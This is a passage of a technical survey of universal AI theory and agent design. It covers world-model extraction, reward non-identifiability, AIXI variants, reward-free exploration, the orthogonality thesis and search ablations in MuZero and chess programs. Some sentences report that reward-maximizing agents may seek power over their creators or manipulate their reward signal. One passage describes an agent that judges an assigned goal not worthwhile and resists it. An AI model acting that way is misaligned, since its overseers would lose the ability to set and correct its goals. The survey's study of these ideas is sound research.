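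The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, is older and better known but much weaker. Richens and colleagues argue that it proves only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. The theorem's well-known conclusion, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, depends on counting this fixed response as a model, even if the agent takes the same action in every state. Such a "model" may contain no information about what the environment will do next, whereas a planner could use the model in the 2025 theorem.

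### Why behaviour does not determine the planner and the goal

In the extraction theorem, the observer knows the agent's policy and goals and infers the environment. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the reward function from the policy and the environment. It normally assumes something about the planner, such as that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such an assumption, favouring simple explanations is not enough to identify the reward function.

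A planner here is any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the agent's biases and errors. Even if the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so that watching for longer can't help, every reward function is compatible with every policy. This is because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

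Take an agent that can pull lever L or lever R and always pulls L. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three degenerate explanations:

| Planner | Reward for L | Reward for R | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always pulls L | 0 | 0 | L |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | L |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | L |

In the first explanation, the agent wants nothing. In the second, it is perfectly rational and wants only to pull L. In the third, it dislikes pulling L and reliably does what it dislikes. A fourth explanation, that the agent prefers R but pulls L out of habit, also fits the behaviour.

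These explanations predict the same behaviour for the agent's current goal, but different behaviour for other goals. Only the second planner would switch to R if the reward for R changed to 2, and only the third would if it changed to −2. Someone who wants to give the agent a new goal therefore needs to know which planner it has, and can't work this out from its current policy alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Suppose that the simplest pair of planner and reward function takes 1,000 bits to describe. Running that planner on that reward function produces the policy, so the policy can't take much more than 1,000 bits. Describing a degenerate pair takes only the policy and a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does", so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest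 pair.

We can't even use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the description is only a few bits longer. These proofs assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The choice of universal machine for AIXI raises the same difficulty.

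Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour wrong answers. Their main argument is that a correct account of a person would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people judge differently between cultures and even from one occasion to the next.

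An observer who wants a unique answer must therefore assume something about the planner or the reward function that they can't infer from behaviour. Richens and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent is competent at the goals it receives, which excludes an agent that tries to fail at every goal. For artificial agents, engineers can also look for evidence in the code, the training process and the network's internal activity, which the impossibility result does not rule out.

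When an agent performs badly, it is similarly unclear whether its predictor or its planner is at fault. In the two-lever problem, lever R is better under hypothesis A. An agent with a short-sighted planner pulls L forever if it gives A a weight of 1/3 and looks two steps ahead. So does an agent with a pessimistic predictor that gives A a weight of 1/1000 and looks 1,000 steps ahead. Richens and colleagues therefore warn that their method may underestimate the knowledge of an agent that plans badly.

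### Why AIQI is not a counterexample

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This seems to conflict with AIQI, the idealized agent that predicts only its own returns but becomes nearly optimal in every environment of its class.

The extraction theorem covers one environment and many goals, while *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can handle many environments with one fixed reward. AIQI doesn't take goals as an input, so an observer can't give it the either-or goals that the extraction method needs. "Model-free" can mean having no explicit world model, or not having even an implicit one. AIQI's design is model-free in the first sense, and Richens and colleagues argue that an agent with many goals can't be model-free in the second.

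AIQI's predictions of its returns might still contain an implicit world model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, investigate this possibility for ordinary model-free agents that learn action values. For any goal, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where the bracket is the reward in the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Reinforcement learning normally uses this equation to find the values in a given environment. Letcher and colleagues take the values as given and solve for the probabilities $P$.

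Suppose that there are three possible next states, for which the bracket equals 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that the action has a value of 0.5. In a deterministic environment the action must lead to the second state, but in a random one it might instead lead to the first or third state with equal probability. A second goal can distinguish these cases. If its brackets are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the action's value is 0.9 if it leads to the second state and 0.2 if it leads to the first or third with equal probability.

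Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, almost any single reward function is enough to determine the whole world model. Natural exceptions include a maze with a reward only at the exit, where all positions at the same distance from the exit have the same value. In random environments, an observer generally needs about as many goals as there are states. For any number of states from four upwards, some environments can't be recovered from any single reward function, even with the values for every policy and every discount factor. In tests on a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough when movement was deterministic, four when wind sometimes disturbed it, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random.

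AIQI has only one reward, so it need not contain a complete world model. It predicts the probability of each possible return rather than just the average, so it could distinguish a guaranteed return of 0.5 from an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8. But if a light changes colour without ever affecting the reward, AIQI can predict its returns perfectly without being able to predict the colour. An agent that might receive goals about the light would need to know more about how the light behaves.

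### Information in a policy and a separate world model

Even if a policy determines a complete world model, the agent may not have that model as a separate part. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Like the Legg-Hutter measure, the extraction method can't distinguish an agent with an explicit predictor and planner from a table that lists the best action for every goal and history.

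Nobody could build such a table for deep goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that even the exponent grows exponentially. A system of realistic size must therefore produce its answers more compactly, and combining a learned world model with a planner is one candidate. But this argument depends on memory limits that are not part of the theorem, and it doesn't rule out other compact methods or a network that mixes prediction and planning.

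The agent may also be unable to use the encoded information for anything new. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find a good policy for any well-defined goal. Letcher and colleagues came close to this in practice with a simulated two-jointed arm. They trained a model-free agent to move the arm's tip to four positions, then extracted a world model from its action values. They trained new policies entirely inside this model, and these were nearly optimal at other goals, including making the joints turn at a particular speed. The original agent accepted only positions as goals, so it could not have been given a speed to reach. Using its knowledge to control speed required a separate extraction algorithm, a new reward function and another round of training.

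## Theory on whether any goal can be attached to a fixed predictor

AIXI seems more flexible than the simulated arm. Its goal is the bracketed sum of rewards in its formula, and one can replace that sum with a different score without changing the universal mixture that makes the predictions.

The other way to change what AIXI aims for is to leave the formula alone and change what the environment rewards. But AIXI's predictor also forecasts rewards, so this change makes its old reward forecasts wrong, and it has to learn new ones from experience. Rewriting the bracket in the formula keeps the forecasts valid and changes only the choice of actions.

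### Utility functions in place of reward

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study agents in which almost any utility function can replace the bracketed reward sum in AIXI's definition. They do this partly for safety. An agent that maximizes a reward signal may seek power at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards they give, so a goal that users can specify directly might be preferable.

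Their *utility function* $u$ gives a number to each history of actions and observations, and the environment need not produce rewards at all. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\,[\,u(h)\,]$$

Here $h$ is the history that results from following policy $\pi$, and the mixture $\xi$ supplies the probabilities. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which $u$ adds up rewards.

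Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the agent needs some way to value the missing 0.1. One interpretation is that the agent dies with probability 0.1, so the utility function must assign a value to histories that end there. The other is that some programs have failed to predict, and the missing 0.1 could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter handle this second interpretation with the *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation.

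The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

| Policy | Value if ending means death | Value if ending means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
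| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If ending means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, because this environment has no smaller reward. Action 2 then looks better, although the predictor and the rewards are the same in both columns. The two readings agree when the smallest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these gaps in prediction correspond to death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, so whoever specifies the goal has to choose between the two readings.

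Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and claiming it in cycle $t$ pays $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. Claiming it a cycle later always pays more, but never claiming it pays nothing. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. The utility function in the prize example is not continuous, because however long the agent has waited, its utility could still turn out to be 0 or close to 1.

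Continuity also helps with computation. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, with estimates that never decrease, then a program can approximate the best achievable value in the same way, as long as we treat missing probability as ignorance. If we treat it as death instead, this can fail when rewards may be negative.

### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

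Laurent Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which keep AIXI's universal mixture but aim to learn about the environment. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with working implementations, notes that their implementation differs from that of the Bayesian reward-seeking agent only in the utility function. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, says they replace the trade-off between exploring and exploiting with pure exploration.

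Leike and Hutter describe two versions. The *entropy-seeking* agent seeks observations that are hard to predict, and the *information-seeking* agent seeks observations that shift weight between its hypotheses. They behave differently if the two-lever problem has a third lever, N, which gives a reward of 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, as the agent already knows. An entropy-seeker gets 1 bit from every pull of N, 0.92 bits from its first pull of R, and nothing from L, so it pulls N forever and never finds out whether R gives a reward. An information-seeker gets nothing from N and 0.92 bits from R, so it tries R. Leike and Hutter therefore warn that noise distracts the entropy-seeker.

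A goal can also depend on the format of the predictions. In another of their examples, two hypotheses are equally likely. Action α produces an observation one time in ten, and that observation reveals which hypothesis is true. Action β produces an observation half of the time, but it is the same under both hypotheses. With either action, the environment otherwise ends. With the raw probabilities, the entropy formula gives 0.43 for α and 0.5 for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one changes the scores to 1 for α and 0 for β, so the agent chooses α.

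This change of goal doesn't raise the degree of incomputability, since near-optimal versions of both knowledge-seekers are limit computable, just as near-optimal AIXI is. But agents that start with the same predictor end up with different ones. After a million cycles, the reward-seeker that looks two steps ahead still gives hypothesis A a weight of 1/3, while the information-seeker knows the truth after one pull. More generally, Leike and Hutter note that the information-seeker learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. If an agent is later given a new goal, it starts with the predictor it learned while pursuing the old one.

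### The price of a model that serves every goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how much more an agent must learn if it doesn't yet know what its goal will be. The result applies to environments with a limited number of states that the agent can see. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, and has to find a good policy from the data it collected.

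Their method has four steps:

1. For each state, learn policies that reach it as often as possible.
2. Run a random mixture of these policies and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of each transition from the counts.
4. For each reward function that arrives, run any standard planner on the estimated model.

If no policy can reach a state with more than a tiny probability, that state doesn't matter, because it contributes almost nothing to any policy's value. With enough data, the model is good enough for all reward functions at once, even if an adversary picks them.

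Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable loss of reward per episode. For one reward function known in advance, the number of episodes needed is about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, leaving out constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues prove that serving every reward function takes at least about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is $S$ times as many. Their own method comes close to this minimum, except that it needs more episodes when $H$ is large. With two actions, 20 steps per episode and a loss of at most 0.1, the formulas give:

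| States | One known reward | Every possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800,000 episodes | 8 million episodes |
| 1,000 | 80 million episodes | 80 billion episodes |

The extra factor arises because a learner with a single goal needs only a summary of where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms. If the learner knows the reward in each room, it can average the rewards it receives. Otherwise, it must estimate the probability of reaching each room, and small errors can add up. Suppose each estimate is off by 0.002, too high for 50 rooms and too low for the others. If the reward is 1 in the overestimated rooms and 0 in the others, the learner will overestimate the action's average reward by 0.1. In the proof, Jin and colleagues place many states of this kind at the end of a branching tree, so that the learner has to study each one separately.

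*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reduces the exploration needed when episodes are long and clarifies when preparing for every reward takes more exploration than preparing for one. This gap is proved when most of the exploration is needed to make the loss very small. When most of it is needed to make success nearly certain, the best known bounds are the same for one reward as for all of them, and whether the true requirements differ is an open question. The paper also cites an algorithm for a learner whose goal will be one of $N$ possibilities. The exploration it needs grows with the logarithm of $N$ and lacks the extra factor of $S$, so going from 1,000 possible goals to a million only doubles that part of the requirement. Preparing for a long list of goals can therefore take far less exploration than preparing for every goal.

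In large environments the learner can't visit every state, so it has to generalize from *features*, numbers that describe each state and action. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) compares two assumptions about what the features capture. If the transition probabilities and rewards are both weighted sums of $d$ features, about $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, however many states there are. If only the values of the best policy are weighted sums of the features, the number of episodes can grow as fast as $2^H$, even in a deterministic environment.

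The hard case is a maze of left-or-right choices. With 30-step episodes, the maze has about 268 million routes, and only one leads to a special state where one of two actions earns the main reward. The learner receives the reward function only after exploring and can't tell from it which action that is, so it must already have found the special state and tried the actions there. After 10 million episodes of exploration, it still has at most a 60% chance of producing a good policy.

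In the same maze, the number of trials needed grows only polynomially if the learner sees rewards while exploring or has a simulator in which it can start from any state. Wang and colleagues conclude that features may have to encode information about the environment's dynamics if the learner gets the goal only after exploring. A compact representation of each goal's value does not replace a model. These are worst-case results, and real environments may be easier than the maze.

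### The orthogonality thesis

Philosophers discuss free goal-swapping as the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines this as the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. For example, a highly intelligent system might have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis therefore concerns only whether the goal can vary, with the predictor and planner taken together.

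In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

Armstrong's first argument is that AIXI works with any reward signal. The theorems about AIXI don't fully support this, since a bad prior can make it fail at nearly anything. But the thesis requires only one capable agent for each goal, and AIXI with a sensible prior may be one. He also argues that a critic must believe there is some goal G that no efficient agent could have. In that case, a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to build such an agent would be bound to fail. So would any society that tried to pursue G itself,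 which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

Even if these arguments succeed, they establish only that for each goal, there is some agent that pursues it. Attaching a new goal to a finished system depends on the stronger claim that the same system can be given any goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong points out that swapping goals is trivial when a programmer has supplied a separate utility function, but that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such part. His later work with Mindermann showed that an observer can't identify a utility function from behaviour alone either.

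### Goals need terms that the predictor has

An agent can use a goal only if it can tell which predicted futures satisfy it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Switching to a quantum model improves the agent's predictions, but the new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. The agent then has to translate its goal into the new model's terms before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and things in a model.

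De Blanc tested a method for translating a goal from one model to another on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's program looked for a way to match the states of the two models so that each could simulate the other as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, it matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

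The new middle position had no counterpart, so the program matched it half to the second old position and half to the third. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle a utility of 0.5, which the original goal neither supports nor rules out. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

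AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its inputs, which stay the same when its beliefs about the world change. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions share this advantage because they apply to histories of actions and observations. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent may manipulate it.

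*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility on the learned model of the environment, so that the agent gains nothing by deluding itself. The designer writes specifications meant to match certain objects in the learned model. This requires assumptions about what the environment contains, so the goal can't be attached to every possible predictor.

This limits what one can do with an existing predictor, but it does not refute Armstrong's thesis, because someone could still build an agent whose model has the right terms for a given goal. Armstrong's argument from AIXI covers only measurable goals, and he explicitly sets aside the problem of connecting the measurements to what they are meant to track.

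### Goals influence what the agent learns

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation between intelligence and values highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, intelligence is never neutral between goals, because an organism's goals came before its knowledge and determined which knowledge it acquired.

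Kaufmann and colleagues ran a small simulation that shows the effect. Each learner started in the middle of a row of 31 positions, with a reward at the right end. A learner that observed the reward spent most of its time on the right, while a reward-free learner covered the whole row. The reward-guided learner needed far less experience to find a good policy for its own goal, but it collected little data about the left half, where a later goal might be.

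This is a strong objection to giving an arbitrary goal to a system that learned while pursuing another. It is a weaker objection to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns which agents could exist, not how they acquire their knowledge. Jin and colleagues also show that the dependence on goals is avoidable, since a learner that can do enough extra exploration can gather data that serves every goal. Their guarantee covers environments with a manageable number of states, and no organism has evolved in such an environment.

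### Whether understanding constrains motivation

Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not keep certain goals. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that to be consistent, every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. András Kornai proposed this argument as a starting point for research on the morality of AI. If it is correct, some goals could not be attached to a predictor good enough for the agent to understand the argument.

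Bostrom's reply begins with David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without some desire. AIXI fits this view. Even if its predictor contained a perfect account of ethics, that account would affect AIXI's actions only by changing its forecasts of reward. But Hutter defined AIXI to work this way, so it shows that a Humean agent is mathematically possible, not that every intelligent agent must be one.

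Bostrom therefore argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, or be built so differently from humans that it has nothing we would call beliefs and desires. He also discusses a character invented by Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man may still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

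That definition is disputed. Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could reach superintelligence requires *general* intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. They conclude that the two premises can't be combined. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Haggstrom (2021) replies that the argument survives careful analysis of these concepts.

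*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability might decide that an assigned goal is not worthwhile and resist it. The Legg-Hutter measure does not assess this ability, since it scores agents only on the rewards their environments provide. If generality includes this ability, a more general agent may be harder to give an arbitrary goal, even if its predictor could represent that goal.

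## Experiments that add, remove or limit planning

One way to test how much an agent depends on planning is to keep its learned parts fixed and change only its search. An experimenter can let the agent search for longer, give it a different search method, or make it act without search. If the agent does worse without search, then search was adding something that the learned parts could not supply. A serious weakness of this design is that search helped to train the learned parts in most of these agents, so switching it off after training does not produce an agent that never planned.

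### A working approximation of AIXI

Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010). They replaced AIXI's predictor and planner with methods that need less computation, and kept the two separate.

The predictor uses *context tree weighting*, which predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits. A simple context tree might use the last bit and, only if that is 0, the bit before it. This tree distinguishes three situations and, in each, estimates the chance of a 1 as $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed that situation so far. For example, after three ones and one zero, the estimate is 0.7.

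Nobody knows in advance which tree suits the environment, so the predictor averages over all trees up to a maximum depth and gives smaller trees more weight, much as Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with the maximum depth, but computing the average takes little computation. At each possible branching point, the method stores an equal mixture of two cases: the tree stops there, or it branches further. In most of the tests, predictions could depend on the previous 96 bits. Like AIXI's predictor, this one takes the agent's actions as input but doesn't predict them.

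The planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation samples one possible future in three steps:

1. Starting from the real history, the planner picks actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. It draws each observation and reward at random from the predictor's probabilities.
2. When it reaches an unexplored part of the tree, it adds a new node there and picks random actions until the horizon.
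3. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, these averages would approach the expectimax values.

The agent came close to optimal play in eight small games without knowing their rules at the start. It also did at least as well as two older general-purpose learning programs. In a ninth game, a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and with more simulations.

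Veness and colleagues then replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, keeping the predictor and the number of simulations the same. This planner simulates each possible first action many times, following it with random actions, and chooses the first action with the highest average reward.

| Game | Tree search | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 |
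| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores are average rewards per cycle. The only large difference is in Extended Tiger, where one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. The agent starts in a chair and can listen for the tiger only while sitting, but it must stand up before it can open a door. Listening gives a reward of −1, the gold gives 30 and the tiger gives −100. In the simpler planner's simulations, an agent that stands up then opens a door at random, however clearly it has heard the tiger. Opening a door at random is worth (30 − 100)/2 = −35 on average, so the planner gives standing up a low value. Its score of −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by listening forever.

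Veness and colleagues suspect that the scores are so close elsewhere because their games were modest, and that learning an accurate model mattered more there than planning several steps ahead. The simpler planner still compares predicted futures, so the experiment shows what a search tree adds but doesn't test an agent without planning.

Veness and colleagues also made the agent take some random actions while it was learning, because the horizons in these games were between 2 and 12 steps, which can be too short for exploration to improve the agent's expected reward.

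A preliminary test used context trees to predict the planner's own choices and replaced the random actions at the end of each simulation with these predictions. This improved the agent's results. Self-AIXI and MuZero also learn to predict their own choices.

### Go and chess without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, has a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the move probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports the program's Elo rating with and without this search. The network alone, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185.

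A 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. As in chess, the rules are already a perfect world model, so the search produces this gap without improving the program's knowledge of how the game works.

Still, AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. But the network had learned from search. In training, the program searched before every move, and the network learned to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game. The program then combined the updated network with search again for the next round of games (DeepMind, 2017).

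Chess shows a similar pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Both have a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which evaluates positions.

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With 400 search simulations |
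|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing a move with the value network requires first working out the position that each move leads to, so the middle column already includes one step of planning. Its figures are 126 to 215 points higher than those in the first column.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to play without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

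The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and memorization can't explain this because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Against other programs its rating was 2299, well below the 2713 of the Stockfish setting that produced its training data. It is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap.

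This network doesn't search when it plays, but it learned from estimates that Stockfish produced by searching. Those estimates took about 8,864 days, or 24 years, of computing time. Ruoss and colleagues describe the result as distilling an approximation of a planning algorithm into a network. Later chess networks that play without search also learned from search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used a newer version of Stockfish as the teacher. The grandmaster-level network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) belongs to the Leela family, which learns from self-play with tree search.

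The network of Ruoss and colleagues also had trouble finishing games. When several moves all won, it gave them the same top rating and might start one winning sequence, then switch to another on the next move. It sometimes drew or even lost from such positions. To address this, when the network rated its top five moves above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if its ratings agreed, played Stockfish's move. The Lichess games therefore used some search, but only when the game was nearly won.

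### Planning in training and planning when acting

MuZero learns its world model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which starts with the rules. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of MuZero's search. During training, the agent uses search to choose its actions, which determine what experience it collects. Search also produces the improved choices that the policy network learns to imitate. After training, the agent uses search to choose its actions in the test.

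They trained versions of MuZero with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks: three video games, including Pacman-like ones; controlling three simulated bodies; the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban; and Go on a 9 × 9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
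| Only to choose actions in training | 66.7 |
| Only to provide choices to imitate | 68.5 |
| Both uses in training, but not in the test | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and in the test | 100 |

The agents that scored 46.7 and 90.3 both acted without search in the test, so the difference between their scores comes from training. That difference is more than four times as large as the gain from searching in the test. An agent whose planner is removed after training is therefore very different from one that never had a planner. Even the agent in the first row looked one step ahead in training, so the comparison may understate the effect of planning.

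Results varied widely between tasks, which the medians don't show. When tested without search, the agent kept at least 87% of its score in six of the eight tasks. In Go, its win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In Acrobot, which involves swinging up a double pendulum and balancing it, the agent kept only a third of its score. Some tasks also needed both uses of search in training. An agent that used search only to choose actions solved no Sokoban puzzles, and one that used it only to provide choices to imitate got no reward in Acrobot.

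According to *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), planning at the moment of action is generally most useful when the policy is weak but the model is accurate. This helps explain why search often added so little in the test, since MuZero's policy was already strong in most of these tasks after long training with search.

### How deep to search

Deep search was often unnecessary even in training. Hamrick and colleagues limited search depth during training and then tested the resulting policy without search. Searching two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance in every task, including Sokoban and Go. Greater depth improved performance further in Go but reduced it in Minipacman, a simplified Pacman.

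A two-step search in MuZero can take the distant future into account because each simulated path ends with a learned estimate of all later rewards. The agent in the lever example also looked two steps ahead, but it ignored every reward after the second step, so it never found the better lever.

Adding search at the moment of action did not always help either. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, far above the number used in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points. They suggest that small errors in the learned model add up over long simulated paths. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) tested a network that proposed where a vehicle should stop to recharge wireless sensors, with a tree search that checked the proposals. With a budget of 32 simulated steps, about one per proposal, the search was no better than the network alone.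 The first measurable gain came at 128 steps, and it was small.

### Replacing one planner with another

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether MuZero's planner is detachable by giving a trained agent a different one. They used *breadth-first search*, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy's suggestions, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, trying all five possible moves and taking the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy without search.

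Replacing the learned model with the real environment didn't solve the problem, so the cause had to be the value estimates. MuZero had learned these mostly from actions that its policy favoured, and they were less reliable for other actions. The usual tree search avoids most of these errors because the policy steers it towards familiar actions. AIXI can have a similar problem with actions it has never tried.

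*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) also suggests that judging futures can be harder than generating them. It tested models that propose a sequence of actions together with predicted images of the result. In each of 64 situations, a model proposed 16 sequences, and the researchers carried out every one. A random choice among them succeeded 50.2% of the time, and a perfect choice would have succeeded 59.4% of the time. Choosing with a learned value estimate succeeded 51.6% of the time, which was not a statistically clear improvement on chance. In 51 of the situations, the choice made no difference because all 16 sequences succeeded or all failed.

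Better value estimates can greatly improve the performance of an agent that searches. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such agent scored 10,486 at controlling a simulated humanoid when it had 20 learned value functions and 4,425 when it had two. At controlling a simulated cheetah, the agent did as well with two as with 20.

*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) presents the most direct challenge to adding search. Its agent has a learned planner that produces a plan without searching. The study kept the trained representation fixed and replaced this planner with a standard search, which samples many action sequences and repeatedly refines the best ones. The average success rate fell to 69.3%. However, the representation came from an agent trained to work with the learned planner, which may have put the search at a disadvantage. Like the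 breadth-first test, this result shows that a planner can depend on the parts around it even when it is easy to replace in the code.

### New mazes and new levels

Hamrick and colleagues tested the common expectation that planning helps agents in unfamiliar situations because they can work out what to do instead of relying on habit. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then put them in new ones. Search with the learned model helped only slightly, and beyond 125 simulations it made the agents perform worse.

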